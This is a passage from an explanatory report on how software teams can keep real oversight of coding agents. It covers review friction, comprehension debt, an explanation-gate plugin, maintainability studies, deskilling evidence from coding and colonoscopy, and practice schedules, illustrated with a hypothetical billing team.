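Users' rejection of correct work is the easiest drawback to overlook, and it grows as the agent improves. In the house-price experiment, asking people questions made them 12.7 percentage points less likely to agree with wrong predictions and 7.9 points more likely to disagree with right ones. The table applies those two changes to agents of different accuracy. It assumes the changes stay the same, which nobody has tested.

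| How often the agent is right | Wrong results no longer accepted, per 1,000 | Right results newly rejected, per 1,000 | How many times costlier a wrong acceptance must be for friction to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 63 | 2.5 |
| 97% | 4 | 77 | 20 |
| 99% | 1 | 78 | 62 |

In the billing agent example, the error rate is 3% and each error costs $4,000. If rejecting a good change wastes an afternoon of a developer's time, worth about $320, an accepted error costs 12.5 times as much as a rejected good change. That ratio is too low to justify this kind of friction on every change. The friction would be worth adding on changes where an error would cost more than about $6,400, before counting the reviewer's extra time. The real threshold may be lower, because a developer who doubts a good change can run another test instead of discarding it.

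The time also adds up, so much depends on where the friction is placed. A 30-second delay before each of 1,000 actions takes more than eight hours, while a delay before only the 50 riskiest takes 25 minutes. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that its researcher Renee Gosline found that well-placed friction improves outcomes with little loss of efficiency.

Safeguards that add friction can fail when they annoy people who are able to turn them off. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, told Communications of the ACM that professionals in medicine or law may put up with friction, but people doing routine work usually abandon demanding systems. Developers do both kinds of work, sometimes within the same hour, and many have switched off their agents' approval prompts.

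Habituation is harder to assess because participants spent only about 15 minutes on the meals and 25 on the houses. A developer who has answered "What evidence would change your decision?" forty times may paste in the previous answer, just as people with approval fatigue press "approve". A team could ask the question rarely and vary its wording, but these experiments did not test whether that keeps people thinking.

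### From single suggestions to long agent tasks

Almost all of this evidence comes from people judging one suggestion at a time. The tasks, such as choosing an ingredient, estimating a house price or solving a puzzle, had a single right answer, and participants could attempt them without help. The experiment on plans is closer to agent work, but its participants were reviewing writing, and the system could not take actions such as charging someone's card.

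Pre-commitment, in which reviewers write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, carries over to agents only if reviewers can produce an answer to compare, and nobody is going to write a 40-file change first. But before the agent starts, a developer can list the files the change should touch, or work out a few bills by hand if the change is to billing code. The developer can then compare the list with the files the agent changed, or the bills with the ones the new code produces.

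Friction also has to come while the user can still change the decision. A participant who rejected a price estimate lost nothing, but a user who rejects an agent's finished work may have to discard hours of it, and later steps may depend on the part that is wrong. Friction therefore makes more sense when the agent presents its plan, and again before it does anything irreversible. Michael Schrage of MIT has proposed such a pause, which he calls Reflective Escrow, though it is theoretical so far. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes it as holding an agent's proposed decision and the reasoning behind it before the agent acts.

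People would also have to start thinking carefully on demand, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that they do not easily switch from quick to deliberate thinking in the middle of a task. In the experiments, participants moved on to the next puzzle or house when they were ready. But an agent that keeps working while its supervisor considers a question creates a backlog, which gives the supervisor a reason to answer quickly. Pausing the agent would remove that pressure, but the team would lose some of the speed for which it adopted the agent.

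Finally, feedback would have to arrive soon enough for people to learn from it. Shaw and Nave told participants within moments whether each answer was right, whereas the billing team might not learn about a double charge until months later. Planted errors could shorten the wait if the team immediately told reviewers which ones they had missed.

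## Keeping people's understanding of what the agent built

A developer can think carefully about an agent's change, accept it for good reasons and still not know how it works. The billing team's code for mid-month plan changes produced correct bills for months. Comparing ten of those bills with hand calculations would have given good evidence that the code worked, but would not have shown how it calculated the totals.

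Not understanding an agent's code causes no problems until somebody has to work with it. To fix a billing bug that charges customers twice, a developer has to find the step that goes wrong. To add a yearly plan, they have to know which calculations assume that customers pay monthly. Customer support staff have to explain disputed bills, and the company has to answer for them even if an agent wrote all the code.

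*Whose Code Is It?* (Seo et al., 2026) found that developers grew less comfortable claiming ownership of code as AI contributed more to it, but stayed equally willing to accept accountability for systems in live use. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), participants who used ChatGPT regarded 44.6% of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 80.8% for those who worked without AI. People may therefore be accountable for code that they don't understand or regard as their own.

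### Comprehension debt and cognitive debt

In 1992, the programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing immature code to going into debt. The team gets its product out sooner, but further changes become harder. Two newer terms extend this idea of "technical debt" from the code to what people know.

Comprehension debt is the gap between what a team understands about its code and what it needs to understand to maintain and change it. Researchers cite Ahmad's *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) for the term. Ahmad analysed the diaries of students who had used AI in software projects. Some had accepted code without knowing why it worked, and one who later wanted to change such code "had a really hard time to even understand simplest syntax".

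*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) traces several meanings of "cognitive debt". Kosmyna and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 in a study of 54 people writing essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest brain connectivity and felt the least ownership of their text. Storey then applied the term to a software team's loss of shared understanding of its system. Oertel and colleagues use it when an individual understands too little of a system to do a particular task. "Comprehension debt" is the clearer name for the billing team's problem, because "cognitive debt" can also mean a decline in a person's own abilities.

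Technical debt is usually a deliberate trade, as Sankaranarayanan points out, whereas people can lose their grasp of a system without noticing.

### How much understanding people lose

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared students who had an agent write their code with students who had to write most of it themselves. The 54 computer science students had 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a larger board. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot based on the same model, GPT-4.1, which could not see their code and supplied at most five generic lines of code at a time. The researchers did not mention that questions would follow.

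The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets quoted in the questions.

| Kind of question | Correct, agent group | Correct, chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
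| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would score 50% on the second kind of question, so developers in the agent group barely recognised their own code. That matters little, since they can always open the file. Their frequent inability to tell what a piece of code was for, even while looking at it, is more worrying.

In a final task, all the students, now with only the restricted chatbot, had 20 minutes to add another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their games. The agent group scored about four percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the researchers' statistical model, starting from a more complete game raised the agent group's score by about 18 points, while weaker comprehension lowered it by about 20. The rest of the difference had no clear explanation.

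When the researchers controlled for how complete the first version of the game was, the agent group did worse than the chatbot group at extending it. This suggests that the agent helped by supplying a better starting point, but that its users were less able to build on it. This comparison is less reliable than one based on random assignment alone, because a student who completed the game by hand was probably a stronger programmer than one who got the same result from an agent. The researchers adjusted for scores on a short programming quiz, which may not capture all of that difference.

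Some habits were associated with lower comprehension. Students who accepted the agent's edits by sending their next prompt averaged 62% on the questions, while those who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%. Students who copied the requirements into their prompts averaged 65%, compared with 74% for those who turned them into technical instructions. Some of these groups had only six or seven members, and the students who reviewed each file already knew more about web programming. Their average was still below the chatbot group's, which was roughly 84%, so reading code carefully may not fully replace writing it.

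The students preferred the agent anyway. Those who had used it recognised that they understood less, but they liked its speed and ease. One said, "I didn't have to think at all." Even the chatbot group rated an agent 3.9 out of 5 for future tasks, the chatbot 2.7, and being able to switch between the two 4.1. A team therefore can't expect people to choose the slower tool to understand more, but it might persuade them to use that tool for selected parts of a project.

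The loss was smaller in an experiment that let people look at their code while answering. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues studied 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers in three countries. Each person did two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes, one with any AI tools they liked and one without AI, in random order. After each task, OpenAI's o1 model wrote questions about that person's code, such as where it performed a calculation or why the person had chosen a particular approach. The team discarded 120 of the 1,170 questions, mostly as trivial or meaningless, and marked the answers itself.

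The median completeness score was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without it, but the median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without it. Participants who used AI had usually finished more of the program, so they had more to explain, which may account for part of their lower share of correct answers.

*How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, a Research-Driven Engineering Leadership newsletter article on this experiment, reports that AI cut the odds of a correct answer by 42%, which would lower a 90% chance of answering correctly to about 84%. The drop was statistically significant only for open questions, such as why the code used a certain approach, and not for questions about where something happened. The results for professionals and researchers alone were in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

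Understanding fell sharply on the task where AI increased output the most. When participants wrote a set of tests from scratch, AI raised median completeness from 42.5 to 100, but correct answers fell from 100% to 67%. This is a concern for teams that rely on passing tests as evidence.

People who prompt an AI system for code still know that code better than a stranger would. Oertel and colleagues had 35 people write one short piece of Java by hand and another with a chat model, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then put errors into all three programs. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in the code they had written, 80% in the code they had generated and 66.9% in the code they had never seen.

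Using the chat model saved about ten minutes of programming and added about 30 seconds to the search for errors. That is worthwhile for a few lines of code, but it may not be for a large system that people have to repair many times. Participants who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. One stopped once the tests passed and said, "That's a problem for my future self." Five others thought that their mistakes while programming had taught them where to look for errors, which may be one reason writing code teaches more than reading it.

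### The explanation gate

A team can also make understanding a condition of using the code. Sankaranarayanan's explanation gate is a plugin for a code editor, and a stronger form of friction than a question about what might change the user's mind. It works in five steps:

1. The plugin detects any insertion of at least two lines or 50 characters at once, which probably came from an AI system.
2. It blocks the insertion and asks the user to explain the code's causal logic, including how it handles "state updates", meaning changes to the information the program is keeping track of.
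3. A second AI model scores the explanation from 1 to 5. It comes from a different company than the model that wrote the code, to reduce the risk that it favours its own style.
4. If the score is 1 or 2, the code stays locked. The second model asks two or three guiding questions without giving away the answer, and the user tries again.
5. A score of 3 or more unlocks the code.

The passing score requires the user to say why the code works as well as what it does. For code that handles a slow reply from a customer's bank, the scores might look like this:

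| Score | What the explanation does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the code or misses the point | "It makes the payment go through." |
| 2 | Identifies one relevant feature | "It asks the bank for the payment's status." |
| 3 | Explains how the parts work together | "It waits for the status before charging again, so a slow reply can't cause a second charge." |
| 4 | Begins to consider limits or unusual cases | The same, plus "I'm not sure what happens if the status request fails too." |
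| 5 | Covers unusual cases and applies the idea elsewhere | The same, plus "It then leaves the payment pending. Refunds need the same protection." |

Sankaranarayanan gave 78 novices, mostly students and recent graduates of programming courses, 90 minutes to build a course-scheduling application. One group had no AI, one had unrestricted AI and one had AI with the gate. He then switched off the AI and inserted a fault that made the application show a course as saved before the database had confirmed it. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the fault.

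| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for the application | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average building time | 88 minutes | 48 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Failed to repair the fault without AI | 8 of 26 (30.8%) | 20 of 26 (76.9%) | 10 of 26 (38.5%) |

The gate group kept most of the gain in speed and output and did nearly as well at repairs as the no-AI group. But the no-AI group's programs were less complete, so that group may have had less code to search. Participants needed an average of 2.4 attempts to pass each gate. Most of the rejected explanations just repeated the prompt or the names in the code, and 72% of the gate group at first called the gate annoying or an obstacle.

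The repair test also suited the gate unusually well, because the gate's questions were about how the code handled state updates and the fault was in a state update. Of those in the gate group who repaired it, 64% said they knew where to look only because of the gate. A gate with questions about rounding might have helped the billing team much less with the double charge. The gate group also spent longer on the code, and Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that slowing down may itself have helped.

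The participants were novices in a single session, and he warns that the gate might only hinder experienced programmers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the code. Today's agents can change dozens of files in one task, and a developer who has to explain every insertion may start pasting in explanations from a chatbot. The gate looks more practical for the few files where a mistake would do serious damage.

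It is less clear whether asking the AI for explanations works as well as giving them. The six people in the unrestricted group who repaired the fault had asked for explanations in an average of 4.2 prompts, compared with 0.4 among those who failed. But the six agent users in Balepur and colleagues' study who asked for an explanation of their project averaged only 64% on the comprehension questions. Both groups are tiny, and people may ask because they are curious or because they are confused.

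### Cheaper practices

A team can ask for explanations without a plugin. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership advises authors to describe the design decisions behind each change and the alternatives they rejected. For the plan-change code, a developer might write: "We charge each day at that day's price. We rejected a single correction at the end of the month because customers would wait weeks for refunds." The developer has to write this personally, because an agent's explanation might be accurate but wouldn't show that anyone understood the code.

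The newsletter also recommends walkthroughs, in which a person goes through the code with colleagues before it is added to the main program. It suggests starting with tests and routine code, where AI does most of the work. Both practices make people put the logic into words, as the gate does, and help whoever inherits the code. But the experiment the newsletter describes did not test either one.

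Some indirect evidence suggests that simpler code helps people understand what an agent built. Students who used an agent in Balepur and colleagues' study understood their programs better when the main file was shorter and had fewer comments. The researchers did not assign anyone to simple or complicated code, so the students who understood more may have kept their programs short. Some students also said that comments had helped them see where to add a feature. Seven of the people whom Oertel and colleagues interviewed already ask for smaller pieces of code at a time, which is easy to try.

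Some coding tools have a learning mode, in which the agent explains its choices or leaves parts of the code for the user to write. Balepur and colleagues leave the question of whether switching modes or planning before coding protects comprehension to future research. Their restricted chatbot is the closest thing to a test of a mode that makes users write code, and the results suggest that users would understand more but finish less. The billing team could use a learning mode for the code that calculates charges and let the agent write the invoice page on its own.

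### Whether AI-written code is harder to maintain

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for the next developer to work on, as it should be if lost comprehension always causes problems later. The preregistered experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, new developers were randomly assigned one of the resulting programs and extended it without AI.

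The new developers took about as long with either kind of program, and the quality of their code did not differ significantly. Any advantage from AI was at most small and very uncertain, and there was no consistent sign of a penalty. This is good evidence that AI assistance does not by itself make code unmaintainable.

The experiment by Borg and colleagues is weaker evidence against comprehension debt. None of the developers in its second phase had written the program they received, so none of them had an author's knowledge of it to lose. They worked with AI-assisted code about as well as with other code, but the experiment did not test whether the people who had accepted that code could still explain it. Borg and colleagues name cognitive debt as a subject for future work. They also ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were common.

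*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026, after developers had merged it (added it to the project's main code). Overall, people and agents later changed or removed agent-written lines at about the same rate as human-written ones. But agent-written lines needed more corrections, mainly bug fixes. Their rate of corrective changes was 46% higher in one statistical model and 49% higher in another, though the true rate could be anywhere from a few per cent higher to about double. The absolute difference was modest, with bug fixes changing 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones within 180 days.

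Review seems to reduce the maintenance burden of agent-written code. That burden was about 6% higher, relative to the same project's human-written code, for every additional ten percentage points of the project's changes that went in without review. But projects that skip review may be careless in other ways, so reviewing more would not necessarily bring the same benefit. Xia and Miller used labels in the projects' records to identify agents' work, so some of the "human" code probably contains unlabelled AI output. They measured corrections rather than how well people understood the code, and agents' code may need more corrections simply because agents make more mistakes.

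Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Vibe Coding* that AI improves productivity on new code, but that the gains shrink or reverse on mature codebases. This would reconcile some of the conflicting results on productivity. It would also fit comprehension debt, since much of the work on an old system is changing things that somebody else decided years ago. None of the studies they reviewed was designed to test the conjecture.

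### When agents do the maintenance too

Some developers have stopped trying to repay the debt. One practitioner interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) has an AI system analyse and fix each bug, then runs tests to make sure that nothing else has broken. The paper describes the debt as "bypassed rather than repaid". In a more extreme case described by Michels and colleagues, the developer Peter Steinberger, who later joined OpenAI, ran about a hundred coding agents on one codebase without reading what they wrote.

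It can be reasonable to rely on code one does not understand. Programmers have always done so, and the billing team has never read the source code of its database. If an agent repairs most faults in minutes, being able to repair them by hand is rarely useful, and it will become less useful as agents improve. However, the makers of a database understand it and thousands of other customers report its faults, while nobody outside the billing team looks after the code for mid-month plan changes.

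Agents also don't do all of the maintenance yet. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made just under half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines, and people made the rest. Six of Oertel and colleagues' interviewees described getting stuck in a loop of pasting in an error message, receiving new code and getting another error. If that happens with a bug that makes customers pay twice, the team has to learn how the system works while customers are still being overcharged.

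Even an agent that never got stuck would need a person to tell it what the right result is. It could stop the double charge by refunding the second payment or by blocking a second switch in the same month. Either change might pass the tests, but only one matches what the company promised its customers. The person choosing needs to know the billing rules and see how each change would affect billing, but may not need to read the code.

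### How deep understanding needs to go

How much a team uses AI is a poor guide to how much of its software it fails to understand. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) argues that someone can delegate heavily and keep the gap in understanding small by testing, explaining and maintaining the results, while a single opaque component can create a serious gap if it is critical. It therefore makes sense to decide how well people need to understand each component based on what they will have to do with it.

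In Balepur and colleagues' study, the agent group was as good as the chatbot group at predicting what would happen if a piece of code changed, but worse at recognising the code and saying what it was for. The researchers suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the program behaves. If the second explanation is right, agent users may keep the knowledge they need to judge results more easily than the knowledge they need to make repairs.

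Everyone on the billing team should be able to say what a customer who switches plans twice in a month owes. At least two people should know how the parts fit together, including which one calculates the charge, which one sends it to the bank and what happens when the bank is slow. Whoever reviews the code that moves money line by line should be able to explain each line, because a fault there can do harm before an agent or a person can repair it. Nobody needs to understand the layout code for the invoice page, as long as the team could discard it and have an agent write a new version the same day.

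## Keeping the skills that people hand over to agents

Knowing how one program works is different from being able to write or repair programs of that kind. After two years of leaving the coding to an agent, a member of the billing team might be able to explain every line of the code that charges cards but struggle to write a replacement. The team will need that skill most when the agent fails, and by then it will be too late to start practising.

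Research on AI and skill covers three effects that need different remedies:

- **A temporary drop** means that someone does worse, or gives up sooner, just after AI help stops. A developer whose agent goes offline at noon may work badly all afternoon and be fine the next day.
- **Failure to learn** affects people who never had the skill, such as a newcomer who has only ever supervised the agent.
- **Decay** is the loss of a skill that someone once had. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, reserves the word "deskilling" for this effect.

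A test given minutes after AI help stops cannot show whether a drop in performance lasts. To detect failure to learn, researchers have to compare beginners who learned with AI to beginners who learned without it. To detect skill decay, they have to test experienced people before and after long use of AI, ideally alongside similar people who never used it. Few studies have tested for decay this way, although many experienced workers worry about it.

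### Giving up sooner after a few minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu, Christian and colleagues, reports three randomised trials that recruited 1,222 people online and analysed 1,058 of them. Participants solved fraction problems in two trials and answered reading questions in the third. Some had an assistant, based on GPT-5, that was given the solution to each problem in advance, so they could just type "answer?". After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip problems and their pay did not depend on their answers, so the researchers treated skipping as giving up.

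| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI help / never had AI | Skipped: after AI help / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The differences in solving were 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations, and the differences in skipping were 0.27, 0.10 and 0.42. The second trial gives the more reliable estimate for fractions. In the first, the researchers removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with an assistant could pass that filter by copying its answers. The second trial instead used a test taken before the AI help. Its effect on solving was small, about one extra unsolved problem for every six people, and its difference in skipping could be due to chance.

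How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second trial, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers. Later, working alone, they solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who said they asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not explain the difference. The remaining 12%, who said they had ignored it, solved 89%, more than the group without AI. People who ignore an assistant that could give them answers are probably more motivated or more able, even though the groups had scored similarly beforehand.

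These trials show an immediate drop, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether it lasts for hours or days. Missed practice may cause part of the drop, because the comparison group had just worked through a series of problems alone. The researchers suggest that quick answers also make ordinary effort feel slow, which would help explain the skipping.

Other experiments had mixed results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Again, participants had chosen whether to ask. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found no reliable difference in later unassisted games between people who had used an AI assistant and people who had not. But those who had explained their thinking to the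 assistant on at least 40% of their turns did better than those who had never had an assistant.

### Learning a new library with AI

Developers often have to learn a library, a package of ready-made code, while using it for work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 developers who used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a library that lets a program handle several jobs at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

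The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports average times of about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, a gap that could easily be chance. AI did help people finish, since four of the 26 developers without it ran out of time on the second task. Scores differed most on debugging, or finding out why code fails, a skill that anyone supervising an agent needs. The developers without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which the researchers think taught them more.

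Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
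| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

People who used the assistant in any of the first three ways scored about as well as developers without AI, or better. Those who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who handed over everything. But the groups were tiny and chose their own methods, and the people who kept asking for help with errors may have been struggling already. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later. The researchers expect a larger loss with agents, because writing questions for a chatbot makes people think about the task, but their experiment didn't test this.

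AI can also help people learn. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which 194 physics students learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from an active classroom lesson. In another study, ordinary generative AI raised students' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain remained a week later. It was larger for students who had asked for explanations than for those who had asked the AI to write for them. People can use AI without failing to learn, but much seems to depend on whether they still do the reasoning.

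However, good work with AI is poor evidence of learning. *Brainrot* describes a trial in which almost 1,000 consultants did better at data science tasks with AI, but Shen and Tamkin note that the advantage disappeared once the consultants no longer had it. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), workplace data mostly shows people using skills they already have and reveals little about whether they are forming new ones. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning on a large scale, and nobody yet has the data to settle this.

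### Whether experts lose skills they already have

The best-known evidence of skill decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI help. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

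The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI system was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall, but nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says the doctors may have had less time or been more tired. He also doubts that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill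 in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

The patients differed too. Those in the later period were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not adjust for it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that inspection time could have made a significant difference. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that critics find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

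Even with AI help, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before AI arrived. This gap could be chance, or something about the later period, such as the workload or the patients, may have lowered detection whether or not the AI was on. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that some trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse.

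A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after, but their rates before and after did not differ reliably once adjusted for differences between patients. Some of these doctors did few examinations in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

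The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill among the Polish doctors may fade once they stop using AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a third study, which covered more than 4,700 colonoscopies at a single centre over three years. That study found no decline in examinations done without AI, although its team included developers of the AI system. It is therefore plausible but unproven that experts lose skill when they use AI.

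Some widely cited studies add little on this question. The essay-writing study that found weaker brain connectivity in ChatGPT users was small, and connectivity during a task doesn't measure skill afterwards. Gerlich's 2025 survey linked frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking, but people who find such thinking hard may use AI more. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21, 36 and then 23 people at a German institute over six months. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how this affected their skills.

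### Regular work without AI

Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who oversee agents regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that experts retrain periodically. *AI as Teammate* describes restoring the lost practice as the most straightforward remedy for skill decay, at least in principle. None of the studies above tested a practice schedule for people who use AI, so a team has to borrow one from other fields.

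Airlines have faced this problem for decades because autopilots do most of the flying. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. A year later, Stephen Casner and colleagues published a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft had mostly held up, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

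That was a small study of a very different job, but it suggests that a programming team should spend its practice time on diagnosing faults rather than writing code. The large gap in debugging scores among the developers learning Trio also supports this. The billing team could spend an hour a week, or 2.5% of a 40-hour week, on a bug from last year. One person would restore the faulty code in a private copy of the service, switch off the agent and give colleagues 45 minutes to find the cause. The colleagues would then compare their answer with the fix that went live.

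Switching off the agent is better than asking people not to use it. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and around a quarter still did after clearer warnings.

With rotation, people alternate between doing the same job with and without AI, so they practise on real work instead of exercises. On the billing team, a different developer each week could make the small changes by hand. The Polish centres ended up with something similar, since they did 47% of their examinations without AI after introducing it, yet unaided detection still fell. Nobody compared these doctors with others who used AI every time, so rotation may have prevented a larger fall or made no difference. A few days without AI may not be enough to maintain a team's skills.

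### Hints before answers, and help that fades

A coding agent can also leave some of the work to the user. If a developer asks why customers are being charged twice, the agent might first suggest checking what happens when the bank doesn't respond, and give the fix only if the developer asks again.

Of these safeguards, hints have the best evidence from AI users. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Students with unrestricted AI did better in practice than students who never had AI, but worse in a later test without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely removed the harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cautions that such restrictions can prevent a loss of skill but have not yet left people better off than learning without AI. In its own experiment, people asked for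 answers less often when they received feedback meant to make them more aware of how they used the assistant.

Liu and colleagues expect measures like these to help only "at the margins", because the temptation to ask for the full answer remains. Hints are also unsuitable in an emergency. A developer trying to stop double charges at two in the morning should get the fix immediately and work out the cause the next day.

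Teachers often give a beginner a lot of help and gradually withdraw it, which they call scaffolding and fading. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) points out that judging when to withdraw support is hard for both human teachers and AI systems. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026) describes a workplace learning tool that lets the learner decide when to start an independent attempt, then limits the help available for that project. The paper says this is not a validated method of fading, so a team that tries fading with an agent is relying on teaching practice rather than on tests with AI.

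A newcomer to the billing team could make their first change with an agent that explains each step, the next few with an agent that gives only hints, and then one without the agent, which a colleague reviews. They should move to the next stage when they can do the work, because a fixed timetable would withdraw help too early for some people and too late for others.

### Protected learning for newcomers

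The evidence that beginners can fail to learn is stronger than the evidence that experts lose skills, so teams should give newcomers priority for practice time. Newcomers also have the most to gain from handing work over, because an agent lets them produce finished code that they can't yet write themselves.

In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) argues that two programmers can produce the same work with AI while one uses it to support practice and the other to replace it, so their output won't show the difference. The study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The records fit the idea that in-person contests where AI is banned can distinguish these two uses, although the study was observational. A manager who wants to know whether a newcomer is learning should likewise look at some of their unassisted work.

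Protected learning means setting aside real tasks for newcomers to do mostly by themselves, and not counting the slower pace against them. Nobody has tested such a policy in teams that use agents. In the Norwegian trial, even the less experienced doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand, and they showed no clear loss afterwards. This slightly supports learning the basics first, but the trial did not include complete beginners or compare different ways of starting.

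### Choosing which skills to keep

A team can't practise everything it has handed over. For each task the agent now does, it can ask three questions:

1. Would someone need this skill to notice that the agent had made a mistake?
2. Would someone need it to take over if the agent failed, before help could arrive?
3. Would someone need it to teach the people who will do the first two jobs later?

If the answer to all three is no, the team can let the skill lapse. Otherwise, it should decide how many people need the skill and how they will practise. It should also consider how quickly they would need it. A developer can look up a forgotten command in a minute, but can't learn to trace a payment fault while customers are being overcharged.

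The billing team might reach these decisions:

| Skill | Why the team needs it | Who keeps it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what a customer owes | To notice wrong bills and teach newcomers | Everyone, by calculating a few unusual bills each month |
| Tracing a wrong charge through the code and payment records | To notice faults and take over | At least three people, through the weekly exercise |
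| Stopping the agent and restoring a backup | To take over | Everyone who is on call, through a drill every three months |
| Writing a billing calculation from scratch | To take over if the agent keeps failing, and to teach | Two experienced developers, through rotation, and each newcomer during training |
| Remembering the payment library's exact commands | Not needed, because anyone can look them up | Nobody |
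| Laying out the invoice page | Not needed, because faults are visible and do little harm | Nobody |

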